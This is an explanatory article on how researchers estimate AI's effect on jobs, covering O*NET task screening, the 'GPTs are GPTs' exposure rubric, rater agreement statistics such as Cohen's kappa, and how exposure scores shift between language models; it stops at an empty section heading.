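# Language models as task screeners and workers as graders: the validity of labour-market evaluations of AI

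## How AI is tested on the tasks of ordinary jobs

Labour-market evaluations of AI estimate how much paid work an AI system can do. Many have two stages. First, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, such as GPT-4 or Claude) goes through a list of job tasks and picks those that look suitable. Models then attempt the chosen tasks, and people who have done the job rate the answers. The result is usually a percentage. In an MIT survey with more than 60,000 ratings, experienced workers judged 60% of the answers usable without edits (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*). Such figures depend on which tasks the researchers included, how they phrased them, whom they asked and what they counted as success.

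### The task list

Most of these studies start from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Its current release, 31.0, contains 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation codes. Each task statement is one short sentence, such as "calculate purchase subtotals, taxes, and shipping costs for submission to customers" for online merchants, or "analyze archival data such as birth, death, and disease records" for biostatisticians. The database also includes ratings of importance, relevance and frequency for many tasks. O*NET staff build the occupation profiles from many sources, including workers in those jobs, occupational experts, job postings and machine learning.

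Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data. They wrote the review for the O*NET programme, where one of them works. O*NET appeals to researchers because it covers nearly the whole US economy in one format, and because those who use it can't be accused of picking convenient tasks.

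However, this format leaves out details that vary between workplaces. *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018), a government filing about the data collection, says the aim is to help users tell occupations apart and warns that the estimates may miss subtle differences between jobs in different industries. A budget analyst at a hospital and one at a shipping firm share the same task statements. The statement about shipping costs doesn't specify whether the merchant has ten orders a day or ten thousand, or whether the tax rules are simple. Anyone testing an AI on the task has to fill in those details.

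### Exposure, performance and adoption

Headlines about AI and jobs tend to confuse the questions of whether AI could help with a task, whether it does the task well, and whether anyone uses it.

Exposure is a judgement, made without testing a language model on a task, that the model could speed up the task by a stated amount. That amount is often half the working time, but Mertens and colleagues required a saving of only 10%. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combines several exposure measures with data on AI use to sort occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. It warns that a category is neither an estimate of the probability of adoption nor a forecast of employment. In *Self-Building Benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) call the conclusions of exposure studies speculative because the studies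 lack evidence of performance.

Performance is how well a model does a task when someone gives it the task and checks the answer. It can be lower than exposure labels suggest, since a judge may overrate what models can do. It can also be higher, because the labels become outdated as models improve. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the theoretical exposure measures it uses are based on AI capabilities no later than mid-2023.

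Estimates of AI adoption, meaning its use in real workplaces, vary with who is surveyed, how firms are weighted and how the question is worded. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of US businesses used AI between December 2025 and early May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the turn of the year, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. The figure is higher still among individuals, about 41% of whom said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). The Census Bureau used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services" but since November 2025 has asked about any business function, so its figures from before and after the change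 measure slightly different things (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Some researchers instead match records of conversations with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot to O*NET tasks or work activities. BLS calls these measures observed exposure. They measure adoption more closely than judgements do, but BLS cautions that they do not directly show whether workers in a given occupation used AI on the job.

Good performance may not lead to adoption. Mertens and colleagues put all the information a model needed into the prompt, but they note that in a real firm, gathering that information may be difficult or expensive, or regulation may be an obstacle.

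### From a task statement to a percentage

The usual pipeline has six steps: screen the tasks, write concrete examples, generate outputs, rate them, apply a cut-off and average the results by occupation. Each step introduces its own kind of error. Some studies skip steps or replace the human raters with software, but the order is fairly standard.

**Screening** is the use of a language model to decide which tasks enter the evaluation. Mertens and colleagues' 10% rule let through about 63% of O*NET tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler kept only tasks that a model could complete from text and data alone, without tools, and that could be tested with a practical exam. This left 149 of 2,058 core tasks in business, computing and management, or 7.2%. The two shares do not conflict, because the studies applied different criteria to different task lists, but a success rate from either study describes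 only the tasks that passed its screen. The screening model can also make mistakes. If it wrongly drops tasks that AI would fail, raters never see those failures and the final success rate is too high. Wrongly dropping tasks that AI would complete makes the rate too low. BLS adds that labels from a language model depend on the particular model and prompt.

Next someone, often another language model, has to write a **task instance**, a concrete example of the O*NET task. For the online merchant it might be an order for three lamps, a delivery address, a tax rate and a table of shipping charges. The example may be tidier than the actual job, in which the address may be incomplete and the merchant has to look up the tax rate. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that self-contained examples leave out much work that depends on opening files, moving through software or going back and forth with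 other people.

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler's study suggests how much a model's score can depend on which model wrote the exam. Three models wrote exams from the same O*NET task descriptions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet took all three sets. On the 13 tasks for which all three models produced a valid exam, it averaged about 54 points out of 100 on its own exams, 26 on those by OpenAI's o3 and 72 on those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, and each exam-writing model also wrote the answer key and scoring script, so the gaps reflect differences in both question difficulty and strictness of marking.

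**Generating outputs** requires a researcher to choose the models, the prompt, the permitted length and the tools. A poor choice can make a model look worse than it is. In the same study, GPT-4o failed to hand in a valid answer almost half the time. When del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler read some of the failures, they found that the model had often explained how to do the exam instead of doing it. One could count that as a real failure, since an employer would be annoyed too, or blame a prompt that different wording might have fixed.

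The next step is **rating** the answers. A human rater may be lenient, tired or unfamiliar with the task, or may miss a mistake in a fluent answer. A language model used as a rater (an LLM judge) doesn't get tired, but it may have other biases.

The **acceptance cut-off** is the lowest rating that counts as success, and the acceptance share is the percentage of outputs rated at or above it. The cut-off is wrong if it does not match what an employer would accept.

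Finally, many researchers **average by occupation**, which means deciding how much each task counts. Putka and colleagues describe studies that weight tasks by importance, frequency or share of working time, and one that counts core tasks double. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler's tests, models scored 81% on the online merchant's subtotals and shipping costs, but 13% on another task from the same occupation, calculating revenue, sales and expenses with accounting or spreadsheet software. The average of the two scores, 47%, is far from both. A job may also be more than its separate tasks. BLS notes that all five of its sources treat an occupation's tasks as independent, with no allowance for bottlenecks, where one task that AI cannot do holds up the rest.

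### Reliability and validity

**Reliability** is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same thing agree. A school spelling test has high reliability if two teachers who mark the same papers reach nearly the same totals, and a pupil who sits a similar test the next day scores about the same. **Validity** is how far the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. The spelling test may have good validity for concluding that a pupil can spell but poor validity for concluding that the pupil can write a good letter, even if the teachers agree on the totals, because spelling is only a small part of writing letters.

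The school could have the pupils write letters instead. That would test the skill more directly, but the teachers would probably disagree more about the marks. AI evaluation involves a similar tradeoff. An automatic test grades a solution to a coding problem the same way every time, but such problems cover a narrow slice of work. Writing to an upset customer is more like ordinary office work, but two managers may well disagree about how good the letter is.

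Putka and colleagues argue that someone who knows a job well may know little about AI, and that an AI specialist may know little about the job. Averaging over more raters removes individual quirks but leaves any gap in knowledge that the raters share. Putka and colleagues propose having several language models make the judgements, several times each, to measure how far the results vary between models and between runs of one model. This is a sensible check on reliability, but it cannot show whether the judgements are valid, because models trained on similar text could agree and still be wrong.

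A high score can also be valid evidence that AI can do a test exercise without being valid evidence that it can do the job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls building complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

### What a score means

Raters usually use an **ordinal scale**, whose points are in order but not necessarily equally far apart. On the MIT survey's scale from 1 to 9, for example, a 9 is better than an 8 and an 8 is better than a 7, but nobody has established that the two steps are the same size.

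In a hypothetical example, model A writes four answers that each score 7, and model B writes four that score 9, 9, 5 and 4. A's mean is 7 and B's is 6.75, so A seems slightly better. But the mean treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. If an outstanding answer is worth far more to an employer, so that a 9 should count as 12, B's mean rises to 8.25 and B wins, even though the raters' judgments are the same.

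A cut-off avoids the spacing problem because it uses only the order of the points, but the results depend on which cut-off is chosen. Raising it from 7 to 8 takes A from always succeeding to never succeeding, while B succeeds half the time at either cut-off. In the MIT survey, raising the cut-off from 7 to 9 lowers the acceptance share from 60% to 27%. A cut-off also discards information, since an answer that narrowly misses counts the same as a useless one.

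To combine five sources with five different scales, BLS converts each occupation's score into a percentile rank among all occupations in that source. This makes the sources comparable but discards the absolute level of the scores. A "very high" category means high relative to other occupations, which could be true even if AI were of little use in any of them.

All of these methods begin with absolute ratings, where the rater places an output on a scale. Raters can instead compare two outputs and choose the better one. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons by human experts as its main measure. Raters do not need to share an idea of what a 7 is to make this choice, and a strict rater and a lenient one can easily choose the same output. But the result is only relative. Both outputs may be unusable, or both excellent, and raters who agree on which is better may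 disagree on whether either is good enough. A win rate against weak human work also means less than the same rate against strong work.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of reliability between two raters is **percentage agreement**, the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 outputs and each accepts 60. If they both accept 45, both reject 25, and disagree on the other 30, their percentage agreement is 70%.

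That sounds respectable, but they would often have agreed by luck. If each rater accepted 60% of outputs at random, both would accept 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and both would reject 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which makes 52% agreement by chance. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often. Here the raters' agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

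Both raters would still report an acceptance share of exactly 60%, because their disagreements cancel out in the total. A study's overall figure can therefore be steady and still be a poor guide to which outputs or tasks are good enough. A steady figure does not prove validity either, since both raters might be too generous. If only one person rates each output, researchers cannot calculate percentage agreement or kappa.

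Kappa also depends on how often the raters accept an output. If two raters each accept 90 outputs out of 100 and agree on 84, their percentage agreement is higher than in the first example, but chance alone would give 82%, so kappa is only about 0.11. Comparing kappas from studies with very different acceptance rates is therefore risky. On a scale with many points, the basic version also treats a 7 against an 8 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 against a 9. Weighted versions penalise the wider gap more, but someone has to decide how much more, which again requires judging how far apart the points are.

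## GPT-4 and human labels in "GPTs are GPTs"

Exposure labelling took its standard form in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). For the paper, both people and GPT-4 went through O*NET and marked the work that a language model could speed up. The title puns on two meanings of GPT. The first is the generative pre-trained transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT. The second is the general-purpose technology, economists' name for an invention such as the steam engine that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Three of the four authors had an OpenAI affiliation, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, teaches at the University of Pennsylvania.

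### The rubric

The labeller imagines a worker of average skill who has a laptop, any tools the task mentions and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model can take in about 2,000 words and knows nothing about the past year unless the worker supplies it. The labeller then picks one of four labels:

- E0, no exposure: the model cannot halve the time the task takes at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
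- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through an interface like ChatGPT, can cut the time by at least half.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would, such as a tool that searches a company's own documents.
- E3, exposure through image capabilities: the model would need to read or create images. The researchers merged E3 into E2 for all their analyses.

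"Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The time savings are estimates, and nobody timed a worker with or without the model. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because annotators could apply it easily and because they wanted a high bar, guessing that real savings would fall short of the estimates.

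E2 is the hardest label to check, because it concerns software that did not exist. One of the rubric's examples is prescribing medication such as antihistamines, which gets an E2 because the model could suggest diagnoses and write the prescription while a doctor makes the final decision. Negotiating contracts also gets an E2, on the grounds that each side could write down its point of view and let a model resolve the dispute, although many people would have to accept the new tool. It is hard to see what evidence in 2023 could have shown that label to be wrong.

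### From labels to scores

The researchers turn the labels for an occupation's tasks into three scores between 0 and 1:

alpha = share of E1

beta = share of E1 + ½ × share of E2

zeta = share of E1 + share of E2

Alpha is meant as a lower bound and zeta (often called gamma in later work) as an upper bound. Beta gives E2 tasks half credit because someone still has to invest in the software. Tasks that O*NET lists as core to an occupation usually count twice as much as supplemental ones.

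Here is a made-up job in a small online shop:

| Task | Type | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' emails | Core | 2 | E1 |
| Check stock in the firm's database | Core | 2 | E2 |
| Pack orders | Core | 2 | E0 |
| Write a sales report from the firm's records | Supplemental | 1 | E2 |
| Sweep the stockroom | Supplemental | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 8. Alpha is 2/8 = 0.25, beta is (2 + ½ × 3)/8 ≈ 0.44, and zeta is (2 + 3)/8 ≈ 0.63. More than half of this job therefore counts as exposed under zeta, but not under alpha or beta.

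The paper's best-known result, which uses beta, is that about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. Because beta gives E2 tasks half credit, an occupation can reach the 10% mark with one task in five labelled E2 and none labelled E1. With the human labels, about 3% of workers have over half of their tasks exposed on alpha, against 49% on zeta, so almost all of the zeta share depends on software that the annotators had to imagine. The 2024 version in *Science* puts the equivalent shares at 1.8% and just over 46% of jobs.

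### Who did the labelling

The human annotators were the authors themselves and contractors who had experience reviewing GPT model output for OpenAI. They knew the models well but had not done most of the jobs themselves. Rock (2023) acknowledged this in a conference talk, *Labor Market Impact Potential of Large Language Models*, and said he had looked into having doctors rate the medical tasks, which would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. "GPTs are GPTs" concedes that good labels for every task would require people who do those jobs or know them in depth.

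The human annotators and GPT-4 also labelled somewhat different things. O*NET links its tasks to about 2,000 broader "detailed work activities", and the annotators labelled all of these but only some of the 19,265 tasks. They mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to, whereas GPT-4 saw each task together with its occupation. Gambling cage workers and online merchants, for example, share the activity "execute sales or other financial transactions". The cage worker cashes cheques in person, while the merchant sends confirmations by email, so one label can hardly suit both. Some of the disagreement between the human and GPT-4 labels must come from this mismatch rather than from different views of AI.

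The researchers adjusted GPT-4's prompt to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels. This is a sensible way to get a usable labelling tool, but it makes the later agreement weaker evidence that GPT-4 would have reached the same judgements independently.

### How often they agreed

Eloundou and colleagues compared three sets of task labels: the human ones, GPT-4's, and GPT-4's under a slightly reworded rubric.

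| Comparison | Score | Same label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and humans | alpha | 80.8% | 0.223 |
| | beta | 65.6% | 0.591 |
| | zeta | 82.1% | 0.654 |
| Reworded GPT-4 and humans | alpha | 81.8% | 0.221 |
| | beta | 65.6% | 0.538 |
| | zeta | 79.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-4 and reworded GPT-4 | alpha | 91.1% | 0.611 |
| | beta | 76.0% | 0.705 |
| | zeta | 82.4% | 0.680 |

The raw agreement in the alpha rows overstates how well the human and GPT-4 labels match. Humans labelled 15% of tasks E1 and GPT-4 labelled 14%, so two raters assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 75% of the time on whether a task is E1. Against that baseline, 80.8% agreement gives a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.23, so the labels match poorly on whether a language model could help without extra software. The same figures imply that humans and GPT-4 agreed on E1 for about 5% of tasks,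 roughly a third of those that humans labelled E1. The labels match fairly well on zeta, which only requires agreement on whether a task is exposed at all, with a kappa of about 0.64.

"GPTs are GPTs" does not report a comparable figure for agreement between two human annotators who label the same tasks. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the human labels comes from GPT-4's errors and how much comes from a rubric that reasonable people would read differently.

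Slightly rewording the prompt changed about one label in four. It also lowered the average beta score across 750 occupations from 0.33 to 0.26, a larger change than replacing GPT-4 with people, whose average was 0.29. "GPTs are GPTs" warns that the labels are sensitive to the prompt's order, examples and definitions, and Rock called the prompts "brittle" in his talk.

Humans and GPT-4 tended to have trouble labelling three kinds of task: those where many people would have to change their habits, such as meetings; those where rules or norms call for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling; and those that existing software already handles, such as making reservations. The authors say they did not study disagreements over labels rigorously. For at least the first two kinds, the annotator has to decide whether exposure means that a model could do the work or that people would let it.

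### Why occupations can agree when tasks do not

Eloundou and colleagues report high agreement at the level of whole occupations, which they show in a scatter plot without giving a coefficient. Agreement can be high for occupations even when it is weak for single tasks, because mistakes can cancel when task labels are averaged. In the online shop, a second rater might label the emails E2 and the stock check E1. The two raters would then disagree on two of the five tasks but produce the same alpha, beta and zeta.

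A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each task score is the sum of a part that depends on the occupation, which both raters see alike, and a part that is random for each task and rater. If V is the variance of the first part and W the variance of the second, the correlation between the raters is

V / (V + W) for single tasks, and V / (V + W/n) for averages over n tasks.

If W is three times V, the correlation between the raters is only 0.25 on single tasks but 1/(1 + 3/20) ≈ 0.87 for averages over 20 tasks.

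The high correlation between human and GPT-4 ratings across all occupations partly reflects easy cases. On every measure in the paper, 34 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, have no exposed tasks, and any sensible rater would place these below writers and translators. There is little agreement about which occupations are most exposed. The top five on beta according to human ratings are survey researchers, writers, interpreters, public relations specialists and animal scientists. According to GPT-4's ratings, they are mathematicians, blockchain engineers, court reporters, proofreaders and correspondence clerks. On zeta, humans labelled 15 occupations fully exposed, while GPT-4 labelled 86.

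Correlation also ignores differences in overall level. If GPT-4 scored every occupation 0.1 higher than humans did, the correlation would be perfect, but more occupations would cross the 50% threshold. Occupation-level agreement is also little evidence that the labels are reliable enough for screening tasks, because screening depends on the label given to each task.

### The labels against records of AI use

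Later researchers have compared the scores with what people do with AI. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to match 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024 to O*NET work activities. They then scored occupations by combining how often each activity came up, how often the AI completed the request and how much of the activity it could cover. These scores correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) reports the same correlation between Eloundou and colleagues' scores and the share of workers who say they use generative AI at work, across 141 occupations. A correlation of 0.73 means the scores account for about half of the variation between occupations.

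This is decent evidence that the scores point to the right occupations, since neither conversations nor survey answers come from anyone's guess about AI. It does not support every conclusion drawn from the scores. Eloundou and colleagues found that higher-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, but Tomlinson and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.13) between their own measure and wages. They suggest that part of the difference is because earlier work did not weight occupations by employment.

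The labels do worse on single tasks. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested GPT-4's 2023 labels against Anthropic's records of Claude use. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen task with recorded use above a randomly chosen task without it, counting ties as half. The labels scored 0.766 on all tasks, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but Anthropic's measure gave them a large advantage. Steele and Cruz (2026) explain in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that the measure counts a task as used only if it drew at least 100 queries and had a beta score of at least 0.5. About 44% of tasks fail the second condition. The measure therefore leaves out any use of Claude for tasks that GPT-4 labelled E0, so the test cannot show that the labels wrongly ruled out a task.

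Among the tasks that GPT-4 had labelled exposed, the AUC was 0.543, close to chance. The only distinction left in that group is E1 against E2, and an AUC that low means that E1 was only about nine percentage points more common among used tasks than among unused ones. (Seven newer models that Mouchel and colleagues tried reached 0.64 to 0.67.)

That is a poor result, but it does not prove that the labels were wrong when GPT-4 made them. The rubric's examples of E2 software include summarising documents longer than 2,000 words and retrieving current facts from the internet. Ordinary chatbots now do both, so the line between E1 and E2 has moved. Usage is also an imperfect measure. Only 7.6% of the matched tasks had any recorded use, and *Who Uses AI?* (2026) finds that usage-based exposure figures change with the platform that supplies the data. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from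 Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), data entry keyers have an exposure score of 89.3% from the 2023 labels and an observed Claude usage of 67.1%. GPT-4 may have overrated the job's exposure, or keyers may use products other than Claude for the rest.

Mouchel and colleagues also varied the half credit that beta gives to E2. They counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, and correlated the scores with Anthropic's usage measure:

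| Credit for E2 | Workers above 0.5 (millions) | Correlation with Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 0.511 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 0.630 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 0.640 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 0.582 |

Raising the credit from a quarter to a half barely changes the fit with usage but more than triples the number of exposed workers. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much credit to give. A correlation with usage, at least, cannot settle it, so the evidence that supports the ranking of occupations offers almost no support for any particular count of exposed workers.

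Comparisons with other indices are harder to interpret. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had language models score the O*NET tasks on four features that might make work automatable in principle, including how much tacit knowledge a task needs and how much training data exists. The index correlates at 0.72 with that of Eloundou and colleagues, which Schaal takes as validation of AI labelling. The correlation shows that the ranking holds under a very different prompt. But both indices come from language models reading the same short task statements, and despite their different aims they may correlate mainly because both separate desk work from manual work. Schaal's index has no positive relationship with indices that predate language models. Steele and Cruz compared seven exposure models, including their own, found that the predictions differed markedly, and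 averaged those of five models.

### What the scores were for

The most direct critique of how people use the scores is *AI Exposure Scores* by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), from the research arm of the AI company Cohere. It points out that the scores reflect early 2023 and describe American jobs, so a Danish study that used them had to drop occupations without a clean match in its own classification. The scores also treat a job as a list of separate tasks, which leaves out tacit knowledge, relationships and the way one task leads into another. Lund and colleagues argue that these limits compound when policy analysts use the scores to decide which workers need protection. According to Cohere (2026), the IMF and the OECD have cited the headline numbers, which also appear in US Senate proposals.

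Eloundou and colleagues anticipated much of this. They wrote that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated". They didn't predict when firms would adopt language models, and they defined exposure to include both tools that help workers and tools that replace them. Their stated aim was to test whether language models are a general-purpose technology, which required knowing whether exposure is widespread and whether it grows a lot once people build software around the models. Small labelling errors hardly affect the first question, since humans and GPT-4 both found some exposure in most occupations. The answer to the second is less reliable, because the gap between alpha and zeta depends on how readily an annotator could imagine new software.

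Lund and colleagues are therefore mostly criticising the scores' users, and they have a point. Steele and Cruz's summary table describes the GPT-4 ratings as the share of a job's tasks that a language model can fully automate, although "GPTs are GPTs" expressly says they do not show this. "GPTs are GPTs" presents the human labels as its primary results, but Mouchel and colleagues use GPT-4's as their benchmark. So does *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, although it notes that the score does not record workers completing tasks with AI. Still, "GPTs are GPTs" bears some of the responsibility. Its abstract refers to workers who "may see at least 50% of their tasks impacted", which a reader who stops there could easily take for a forecast.

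Lund and colleagues recommend updating measures as models change, combining several indices, and giving workers a larger role. In their review for the O*NET programme, Putka and colleagues also propose multiple indices for O*NET, 16 in all. Only four focus on how well someone performs the tasks of the job. Another four cover what psychologists call contextual performance, such as helping colleagues, which seldom appears in a list of tasks.

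## The same tasks labelled again by newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and an obvious way to update its 2023 labels is to give the same rubric to a newer model. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, did this with GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. They kept the O*NET tasks and the rubric of Eloundou and colleagues, so only the labelling model changed. The models agreed on just 57% to 73% of task labels, and mean exposure ran from 0.14 to 0.51, according to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*

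Gemini gave the lowest scores and Claude the highest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 between them. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a reason not to rely on one model. The gap between models is very wide for some occupations. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists are 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude.

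Published accounts differ on what the 14% and 51% measure. In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin calls them shares of occupations with "high direct exposure". Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* calls them shares of the average job's tasks and gives a separate range of 3% to 51% for occupations at high risk. The Northwestern version fits the original paper's abstract, which describes a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure.

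### Why the models disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the rubric puts tasks with a lot of human interaction in E0 but doesn't define "a lot". Claude tended to label managing and supervising people as exposed, so it gave high scores to occupations from chief executives to factory-floor supervisors, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. Either reading is defensible, because a factory supervisor writes rotas and incident reports, which a language model could speed up, but also walks the floor and settles arguments.

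Newer models may also give different scores because their training data includes information about more recent AI. GPT-5's scores were about twice as high as GPT-4's on average, and Yin attributes part of the rise to this information, which GPT-4's training data lacked. If so, GPT-5's labels are more current, but they also depart from the rubric, which describes a system that can take in about 2,000 words. A model's age can't explain all the differences, though, because Gemini 2.5 is much newer than GPT-4 and still gave the lowest scores.

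Yin and colleagues therefore warn against updating exposure scores by running an old rubric through a new model. If the scores rise, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from better AI and how much comes from the new model applying the rubric more generously.

The Financial Times notes that GPT-4's labels, the oldest of the four sets, match recorded AI use best. If the usage measure is Anthropic's, this is weaker support for GPT-4's labels than it seems, because that measure counts a task as used only if GPT-4 had labelled it exposed.

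The choice of model also affects what economists conclude. Yin and colleagues put each set of scores into a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time in more exposed and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. For counties, one model's scores produced a statistically significant negative effect, while another's produced a positive effect that was not significant. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor overstates this as a prediction of employment losses under one model and gains under another, since an insignificant estimate is poor evidence of gains. Still, someone who read only one of the analyses would form a different view of AI and jobs from someone who read only the other.

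### How another study found close agreement

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink knew of these results and checked their own index for the same problem. They scored 17,951 O*NET tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI. For single tasks, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.868 to 0.898. For whole occupations, Gemini's scores correlated at 0.971 with GPT's and 0.965 with GLM's.

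Their rubric instead rates how feasible it would be to train an AI on a task by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with scored feedback. The labeller first decides whether the task needs a physical body, and if it does, the task scores zero. Every other task gets eight scores from 1 to 10, for features such as whether anyone can verify the result and whether software can imitate the setting. The index is the average of the eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Each judgement is fairly narrow, and errors in one can offset errors in another. The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues relies on a single broad judgement about time, and a small difference of opinion can change the label.

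The zeros also raise the correlation substantially. About 44% of tasks fail the physical test, and the models agree on whether a task fails for 93.6% to 95.3% of tasks. The overall mean of 29 implies that tasks which pass average roughly 52. If the standard deviation of those passing scores were 15, and two models agreed on the physical test 94.5% of the time but gave unrelated scores to the remaining tasks, the correlation across all tasks would still be about 0.75. The reported correlations are higher than that, so the models' scores for desk work must also agree to some extent, but much of the agreement is about which tasks, such as dishwashing, fail the physical test.

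Unlike the share of identical labels, correlation also ignores differences in level. Here is an invented example in which model B scores every task 0.20 below model A:

| Task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft payment reminders | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Summarise supplier contracts | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Reconcile invoices | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Prepare the monthly budget | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Interview job applicants | 0.25 | 0.05 |
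| **Tasks above 0.5** | **4 of 5** | **1 of 5** |

The two models rank the tasks identically and their scores have a correlation of exactly 1, yet three of the five tasks fall on different sides of the threshold. A researcher who screened tasks with model A's scores would send four to the human raters, while one who used model B's would send only the payment reminders. An AI that writes good reminders and bad budgets would then get a much higher success rate under model B's screening.

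In the study by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, the levels were also close, with occupation means of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, which the correlations alone could not have shown.

Differences in level also don't explain all the disagreement that Yin and colleagues found. Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate with each other". This is hard to reconcile with other evidence, mostly from a study of British jobs, that rankings are fairly stable.

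### Nine models on British jobs

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) had nine models rate 44 general work activities, such as selling or writing long documents, in each of 25 groups of occupations, for a total of 1,100 combinations. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Z.AI and covered several generations, from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to GPT-5.6 Luna.

The researchers lowered the required time saving from 50% to 25%. They also asked for a probability for each of the four exposure labels instead of a single choice. The score for an activity is then

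score = P(E1) + ½ × [P(E2) + P(E3)]

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.3 to E0, 0.4 to E1 and 0.3 to E2, the score is 0.55. Henseke and colleagues calculated a job's score by averaging the activity scores, weighted by how important workers in the British Skills and Employment Surveys said each activity was in their own work.

The models produced broadly similar rankings, with rank correlations between pairs ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81. But the scores themselves differed so much that the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was under 0.1% with one model and 38% with another.

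Those extremes can arise even though the means only ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, because job scores bunch together and a modest shift in the mean moves many jobs across the threshold. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, raising the mean from 0.29 to 0.46 would raise the share above 0.5 from about 2% to 34%.

Henseke and colleagues then changed one feature of the rating process at a time and measured how consistently two ratings ordered the 1,100 combinations. They used an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the ratings are perfectly consistent and ignores any constant difference between them.

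| What changed | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Nothing but the random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |
| Company | 0.756 |

Running the same model twice is therefore a weak test, because it misses the larger sources of variation. Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking about as much as switching companies. Mean exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.38 to 0.29 over three generations of Gemini, while for OpenAI's models it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then fell back to 0.35, so neither company's scores rose steadily with newer versions.

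The choice of rubric may help explain why Yin and colleagues found so little agreement. When Henseke and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the original 2023 rubric, with one label per task, its ranking correlated at only 0.57 with its ranking under the new rubric. That is lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. Some of the drop comes from ties, which are common when a rubric has only three possible scores. Still, changing the rubric seems to affect the ranking at least as much as changing the model.

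### From labels to labour-market estimates

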